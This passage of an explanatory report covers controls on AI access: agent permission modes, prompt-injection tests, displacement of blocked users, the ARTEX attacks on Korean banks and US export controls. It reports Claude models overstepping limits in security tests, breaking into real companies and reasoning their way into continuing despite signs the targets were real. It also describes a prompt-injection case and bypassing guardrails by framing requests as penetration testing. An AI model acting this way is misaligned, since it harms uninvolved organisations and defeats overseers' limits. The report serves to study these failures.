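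Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so human review added almost nothing. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may be more careful when they could lose their own work.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A default that asks about everything can therefore leave some people less protected than one that asks less often, because they may avoid the prompts entirely.

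### Asking less often, or closing off the environment

Coding agents' permission modes take three main approaches:

| Approach | What the agent can do alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Very little | Users approve without reading, or turn the prompts off |
| Check risky actions only | Reading and routine edits | The rule or classifier may misjudge what is risky |
| Closed environment | Anything inside the environment | Many tasks need files, accounts or networks outside it |

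Mistral and OpenAI also use the middle approach. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that can change data, but whoever builds the agent can change this default.

Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the current project, where the developer can review and reverse the changes. A classifier checks most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

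Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This supports Li and Zhao's view that authority is hard to infer from text, although the classifier judged it correctly most of the time.

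Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A closed environment offers firmer protection for tasks that fit inside it, because the limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. But each new tool needs configuring, and an agent that has to answer email needs an outside connection.

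### Dots that send email and buy things

OpenAI's dots work mainly through such connections. A dot has its own computer and can keep working when its owner is away. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that dots were available to Plus subscribers worldwide and on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can also set their own rules and that OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it reads connected apps with tools that can't change anything. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's example of a dot that noticed its owner had forgotten to invoice a publication,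 prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

OpenAI is stricter about purchases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that before each purchase the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The agent never receives the real card number, and OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved. Most people buy things far less often than a coding agent runs commands, so they may take longer to start approving these prompts without reading them, though nobody has published a test of this.

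OpenAI expects that users will eventually let dots buy things without asking, within limits on spending, category or time. Software can easily enforce a limit of $50 a week on groceries, but it's harder to check that a dot bought the groceries its owner wanted. Dots are also gaining access to more accounts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Some businesses set their own limits. Amazon, for example, stops agents from buying on its site.

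### When an outsider gives the instructions

An agent that reads email and websites also reads text written by third parties. Prompt injection happens when the agent treats such text as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, based on their calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent finds a web page containing a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's email and send it to another site.

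The attacker in this example misuses the model without having an account. Identity checks would not help, because the account belongs to an honest customer and the attacker uses that customer's permissions. Limiting those permissions would help, because the attack needs an agent that can both read the user's email and send information to an unfamiliar site. It would fail if the agent could see only the calendar, or if the user had to approve the message and read it carefully.

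Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Automatic review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without permission checks, which is evidence against Li and Zhao's claim that training can't teach a model to resist such attacks. The test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser tools, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

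### Security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody was misusing the models, but the incidents show what can happen when a capable agent has unclear authority and more access than anyone intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions, because the tests were meant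 to measure their full ability.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real customer or business records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
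| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic had authorised attacks on the fictional targets, but it had no authority to approve attacks on companies that had never agreed to a test. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and the open connection let the models reach far more than Anthropic realised.

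Much of the fault was therefore in the set-up. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had confirmed that the machines were offline, and no monitor was ready to stop a run. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model).

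By September Anthropic had changed its view. It still believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

Mythos 5 showed both most clearly. When Anthropic gave other copies of the model individual results from the session without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When researchers edited the session to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model carried on attacking in most re-runs, so its original decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed.

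Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may do it less often to a real company. Still, the results suggest that telling a model its limits is not enough.

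A working block on network access would have stopped all four incidents, whatever the models believed, which supports both papers' case for limits outside the model. The incidents fit less well with Ng and colleagues' claim that people can see when a formal rule has failed and fix it within hours. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not start looking until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

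Li and Zhao go further and suggest removing some of the defences trained into models, since an outside check would make them unnecessary. That looks risky because in these incidents, once the outside limit failed, only the model's own restraint was left. Additional outside limits would also have helped. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. The current account of how blame is divided comes from Anthropic itself, and METR is now conducting an independent investigation.

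Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep cyber tests offline by default, verify this before every test and monitor each run live. Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Partners should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a model that finds a statement about its environment is false has to decide what else might be false.

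## When blocked users go elsewhere

Each control described so far covers one company's product or one owner's agent, so anyone it stops can look for another way to get the same help. Displacement is the movement of blocked users to another product, route or model. It takes three forms:

| Where the user goes | Example | Who could stop them there |
|---|---|---|
| Another route into the same model | A non-subscriber edits pictures on Grok's website instead of X, or a banned customer returns through a router | The same provider |
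| Another company's model | A user whom Claude refuses tries DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model | The other company |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls | A user runs the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on rented hardware | Nobody with control over the model |

A provider can act against the first form itself, as OpenAI tries to do with its approval rule for routers. To limit the second, it depends on a competitor that may have looser rules or want the extra customers. The third is permanent, because a developer cannot recall a file that people have already copied.

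### How much misuse a block prevents

A simple formula shows how displacement reduces the benefit of a control:

misuse prevented = *B* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

*B* is the share of attempts that the control blocks, *d* is the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, and *s* is their success rate there as a fraction of their rate before the control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6. Of 100 attempts that would have succeeded, the control blocks 80. Half of those (40) move elsewhere, where 24 succeed. The control has prevented 56 of the 100, or 0.56. The provider would record a fall of 80, because its records don't include the 24 that succeeded on another company's product.

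Casual abusers mostly give up when a product stops them, so their *d* is low. Skilled attackers have a goal and know the alternatives, so theirs is close to 1. The next table, also invented, compares the two groups:

| Misuse prevented | Casual abusers (*d* = 0.1) | Skilled attackers (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Half as much blocked (*B* = 0.4) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
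| Better alternative (*s* = 0.9) | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Worse alternative (*s* = 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A provider reduces casual misuse most by blocking more attempts (*B*), because so few casual abusers move elsewhere that the quality of the alternatives (*s*) makes almost no difference. That quality matters most for skilled attackers. If a provider blocks 80% of their attempts, it prevents more than half of their misuse when the alternatives are poor, but very little when they are nearly as good.

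The formula has no upper limit on *s*. If blocked users find a product with weaker refusals than the one they left, *s* could exceed 1, and with *d* = 1 the control would then increase misuse. The formula also treats every success as equally harmful.

### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

Nobody has published a measurement of *d* for a major AI product. The closest evidence comes from websites for sharing sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest of these sites, shut down after a service provider cut it off.

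Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and, on the unnamed sites, contributors who had not posted in the previous two months.

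They used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the two shocks. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked it before the shocks. They used this mix to predict the section's later activity and compared the prediction with the real count. They then repeated the calculation on the other sections, which the shocks should not have affected, to see how often an equally striking change appeared by chance.

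| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the prediction | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
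| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

Six of the seven measures were higher than the method predicted, but neither the small rise in Website B's fakes section nor the fall in its celebrities section was statistically significant. The 4chan result is the least certain of the other five. Its change was the most extreme of the ten sections compared, so its *p*-value was the lowest possible, but comparing only ten sections limits how low that can be. The site had also been offline for much of the fortnight before the vote. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as the requesters' wives, coworkers or classmates.

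Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shocks moved this activity around without reducing it. They have good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the shocks caused the rise. Website A's increase began in mid-March, before the House vote, perhaps because users anticipated the law or because of a British online safety deadline that month. If image generators improved in the summer of 2025, deepfake sections would also have grown faster than other pornography without any new law, and comparing the two could not correct for that.

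The study did not follow individual users from one site to another either. Website A gained about 111 extra newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or roughly 2,560 in total. MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its entire existence, so they would not account for the whole increase even if all of them had moved to Website A. Some people who had only browsed MrDeepfakes may have started posting, and the count could include the same person twice, but much of the rise was probably growth rather than displacement.

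These results may have little bearing on the casual users who asked Grok for bikini pictures. Website A shows its deepfake section only to registered users, so people who use it have deliberately sought it out. Earlier research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found motives such as money, power, revenge and a wish to silence the victim, which all remain when a website closes. By contrast, most people who used Grok in this way were already on X for other reasons.

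The two groups also lost different things. MrDeepfakes users kept their image-making software when the site closed, so they needed only another forum to share images. A person who lost free editing on X had to find a new generator, upload a photo and publish the result themselves. For these reasons, *d* was probably much lower on X, but it was not zero, since somebody with no software or skill can ask a stranger on 4chan's request board to make the picture.

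### Why access controls may fail once similar models are public

Skilled hackers will usually look for another tool, so the effect of a block on them depends on *s*. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the alternatives will be good enough to defeat access controls. They accept that a developer who offers a model only through an API can monitor its use, enforce policies and cut off access, but only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Other developers may publish the weights of a similar model, and a closed model may leak or be copied. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, and the developer cannot update the safeguards on copies it doesn't control. As similar models spread, restricting any one of them reduces overall misuse less and less.

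Their argument is stronger because criminals don't need the best model. Zhuo and colleagues describe attackers who want to make the most money from many victims and can still profit if they often fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker uses a closed model to try 10,000 websites at $1 each and breaks into 50. With a downloadable model half as good, the attacker would break into 25, but could spend another $10,000 to try 10,000 more websites and reach 50 again. If each break-in earns $1,000, the profit falls from $40,000 to $30,000, but the number of victims stays at 50.

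However, more attempts can't always make up for a lack of skill. An attacker who wants to break into one particular well-defended company can't move on to other targets, and may never succeed with a weaker model.

Zhuo and colleagues also rely on access controls in their own proposals. They want developers to train agents to attack systems so that defenders can learn what attacks to expect. These agents would run only in closed, audited environments, and developers would release them in stages according to their measured ability. The public would get separate agents that can only defend. This makes sense if a new capability is still rare, since access controls can keep it from most attackers for a while.

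### What defenders can do with the delay

The best reply to Zhuo and colleagues is that even a temporary restriction gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. How much that time helps depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

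The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In an October 2026 note for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three practice networks. Kimi's developer published the model's weights in November, five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5. Anthropic requires identity checks and approval for access to Mythos, and this suggests that those controls kept that level of skill from becoming generally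 available for about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic now has more capable models.

Suppose defenders fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month. They would fix 39% in three months (1 − 0.85³) and 62% in six. If open-weight models stay six months behind, defenders get six months with each new capability before it becomes freely available. But they benefit only if they can use the restricted model during that time, so access programmes that admit too few defenders waste part of the delay.

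Repairs also have to reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so faster repairs could help attackers if the updates are slow to arrive.

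After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he thought work on repairs had accelerated, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign of "the system working". This suggests that defenders are working hard in the time they have, but it doesn't show that they are fixing flaws faster than attackers can find them.

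### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI to break into South Korean financial companies and steal customers' data. The security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacks to shared infrastructure and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

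The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source agent for penetration testing that a Chinese security engineer had released in July. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it connects to models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek and directs them through an attack. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash.

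The attacker also used Claude Code, which can run on other companies' models, and ran some sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that nobody has reported which model the other sessions used. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

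Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. Regulators later confirmed that 16 financial companies had been hacked, exposing the details of roughly 100,000 people. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached.

Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When asked in an interview for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) what the AI had enabled this person to do, he answered, "All of it." The attacker got in through less protected systems, such as one that loan brokers used to check applications, and Meyers also blamed the banks, saying poor security on those systems had let the attacks succeed.

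These attacks are not clear evidence of displacement, because no one has reported that a provider blocked the attacker first. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that criminals who use ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models because they are capable enough, cheap and show no observable guardrails when a request is framed as penetration testing. The attacker may therefore have started with DeepSeek. The case is better evidence about *s*, because a cheap model was good enough against poorly secured websites. Stricter rules on the most advanced closed models might therefore have made no difference.

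### What verification or monitoring could have changed

Checks on Claude would probably have done little to stop the attack. CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX for most of the work of finding flaws and breaking in, and turned to Claude for help selling the data. Blocking that request would have come too late to prevent the theft. Anthropic's filters also would not have covered the sessions that ran on GLM-5.3 or Grok, which are other companies' models.

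An identity check at DeepSeek could have mattered much more, since the attacker used DeepSeek's model for most of the work. But according to CrowdStrike's report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller. If DeepSeek had checked its own customers, it might have seen only a legitimate business. To keep the attacker out, it would have had to make resellers verify their customers, much as OpenAI now requires approved intermediaries to deal with misuse.

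DeepSeek could have filtered the requests on its own servers without knowing who the attacker was, even if they came through a reseller. A filter that allowed any work described as penetration testing would have let them through, because the attacker had written standing instructions that described the work that way. Requiring proof of permission to test a bank would have stopped this attacker, unless they forged the documents, but it would also have stopped an honest tester who didn't have them.

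Such a filter might have led to the third form of displacement. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so the attacker could have rented hardware and run the model without any provider's filter. This would have cost more and taken some technical knowledge, which could have been a real obstacle for someone who relied on AI for nearly everything but would not have stopped an experienced group.

CrowdStrike reconstructed the campaign from session histories and configuration files that the attacker had left on servers open to the internet. A more careful attacker would not have left those files, and CrowdStrike would have had far less evidence. DeepSeek or its reseller could have seen much of the same activity as it happened, and might have detected the attack, if either kept records and looked at them.

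ARTEX's own safeguard was a written request not to use it on real systems. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the code after the attacks became known. Others had already copied the code, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to the FBI.

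On 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew the code, a China-linked espionage group began using ARTEX on a much larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group ran it on DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike did not identify the second model, so it isn't clear whether a stricter provider could have slowed the group.

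ARTEX also makes displacement easier. A user banned by one provider can connect the same tool to another company's model without learning new software. This could bring unskilled attackers' *d* closer to that of experts.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a product adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose people use an image generator to make 1,000 abusive pictures, and they would have made 300 of them with other tools if the generator had never existed. The generator's marginal harm is 700 pictures. Withdrawing the product blocks every attempt to misuse it, so *B* = 1 in the formula and the marginal share is 1 − *d* × *s*.

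A product can have a high marginal risk even if it can do nothing new. "Nudifier" websites could already make sexualised images of real people before Grok offered one-click editing on X. Anyone who moved to a nudifier after X restricted Grok would get a picture at least as harmful, so *s* may be close to 1 for intimate images. But most people had never used a nudifier, so *d* was probably low, which kept the marginal risk high.

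With hacking, the marginal risk depends more on what the model can do. Serious attackers will try the alternatives, so a closed model adds the most risk when it can break into systems that no freely available model can. Open-weight models currently take around half a year to catch up, and they may already match closed models at attacking badly secured websites. A polished product that anyone can use could still add risk by attracting people who would never have set up ARTEX.

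The benefits of keeping a tool available also differ. A bank can use a hacking model to find its own flaws before a criminal does, so restricting the model can leave the bank less secure. A tool that makes sexual images of people without their consent gives its potential victims no such protection, so a company has much less reason to keep it available just because other tools exist.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies rely on it at once. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and every attacker blocked by one company would switch to another. If only one company adds safeguards, it prevents no misuse, because *d* and *s* are both 1. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no marginal risk, even though all four could prevent much misuse by adding safeguards together, if no equally capable model were free to download.

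## Government and legal control over who gets access

A government could make all four companies in that example add safeguards at the same time. Requiring safeguards is one of three powers governments now use over frontier models. They can also decide who may use a particular model, which is much more direct control, and penalise a company for the design of a product that has already hurt people. The United States decided who could use two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order making government vetting voluntary.

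### The order and the letter

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs the US National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with two main parts. A developer could give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before any other outside partner received it, and the developer and the government could choose those partners together.

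One clause bars the government from using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models, but only this section, and the government had other legal powers, including export controls. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the voluntary arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter placing both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. They applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

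The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. GovConWire repeats a report that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. A provider can only enforce a rule about users if it knows the relevant facts about them, and a login and a bank card don't reveal citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

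### What the government was trying to prevent

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic says the jailbreak involved Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration feared that hostile foreign users could use a jailbreak to access the hacking skill that Fable shares with Mythos.

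Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In the displacement formula, *s* was therefore close to 1 for this technique, and blocking Fable would have prevented almost no misuse of this kind. Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless security work as a safety margin, and it argues that Amazon's technique unlocked only work within that margin.

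Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed with the company. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company, so he isn't fully independent either, but nobody in government has published evidence that contradicts him.

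The government's caution is easier to defend as a response to uncertainty. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model at the time, and it had warned that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). An official who learns of a narrow jailbreak can't be sure that a broader one won't soon follow. That uncertainty could justify a short pause while experts looked at the evidence, but it is a weaker justification for barring a British hospital or a Canadian bank without giving Anthropic a written explanation.

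### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable stayed offline for several more days, although it has far stronger safeguards. That order makes sense only if the government trusted the selected Mythos users more than it trusted Fable's filters.

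The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, before a broad release
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly
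- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard

These don't appear to be legally binding, since Anthropic described them as its own commitments and proposals, some of which extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation. They also give the government a continuing say in who gets access. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5. The government also reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier of the verification programme that Anthropic announced in October.

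Anthropic is also drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft uses four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Officials might have waited for more evidence if they had seen such a score in early June. But companies would be writing the scale that governments use to judge them, and a developer whose model is offline has a strong incentive to score its own jailbreaks low.

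### OpenAI's list of customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first because the government had asked for a limited preview. Accounts differ on who chose the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. AsiaOne also described the customers as government-approved.

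This was formally a request that OpenAI could have refused, but it's hard to call its consent entirely voluntary. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request to pause its release, and an export control letter had followed.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration approved a general release on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named three officials involved, including Lutnick, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which they raised concerns for the company to resolve. Nobody published the criteria or the list of customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the arrangement had no law, process or oversight behind it.

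### Laws that require safeguards

Most legislation on frontier models leaves the choice of customers to the provider and concentrates on how the provider manages risk. The main rules differ in how much they demand and whether companies can opt out:

| Rule | Main duty | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Binding on providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
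| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks | Voluntary to sign |
| California's SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks | Binding on the largest frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
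| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

The European code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duty and show in another way that it does. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter gives examples of suitable safeguards, including filters on requests and answers, and staged access that starts with vetted API users. European law therefore treats several deployment-level controls as good ways to reduce risk but doesn't require any particular one.

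*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office also has legal powers to demand information, evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are set out in published articles of the Act, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. RUSI is less satisfied with the code's provisions for independent evaluators. Developers have to give them "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term, so a developer and a tester can disagree about whether a few weeks with an ordinary API account is enough.

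California and New York require companies to write rules and follow them. Neither state tells a developer which filters to run or whom to give access, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. Publishing the rules partly makes up for this, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare what companies promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies as large as these.

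The White House Accord contains voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could be valuable if companies let them examine figures that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published, such as how often verified users abuse their access.

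### Penalties for Grok

A regulator that investigates after harm has occurred doesn't need to predict which product will cause it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over the sexualised images that Grok was posting. It is examining whether X met its duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect people in Britain from it. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, under the EU's Digital Services Act, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the site. Both investigations concern the company's decisions, so X would gain little by blaming the users who requested the images.

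The maximum fines are 10% of worldwide revenue in Britain and 6% in the EU. How well they deter companies depends on how likely companies think a fine is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with €3 billion in annual worldwide revenue sees a one-in-four chance that launching a careless feature will lead to a fine of half the EU maximum, or €90 million. The expected fine is then €22.5 million. If the company puts the chance at one in twenty, the expected fine falls to €4.5 million, and a feature that brings in many new subscribers may be worth the risk.

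The EU's ban on undressing tools, which took effect this month, applies even before anyone complains. It is easiest to apply to apps used only for this purpose. A general image editor can usually do the same thing unless its provider prevents it, so the ban's effect on products like Grok depends on the safeguards regulators require.

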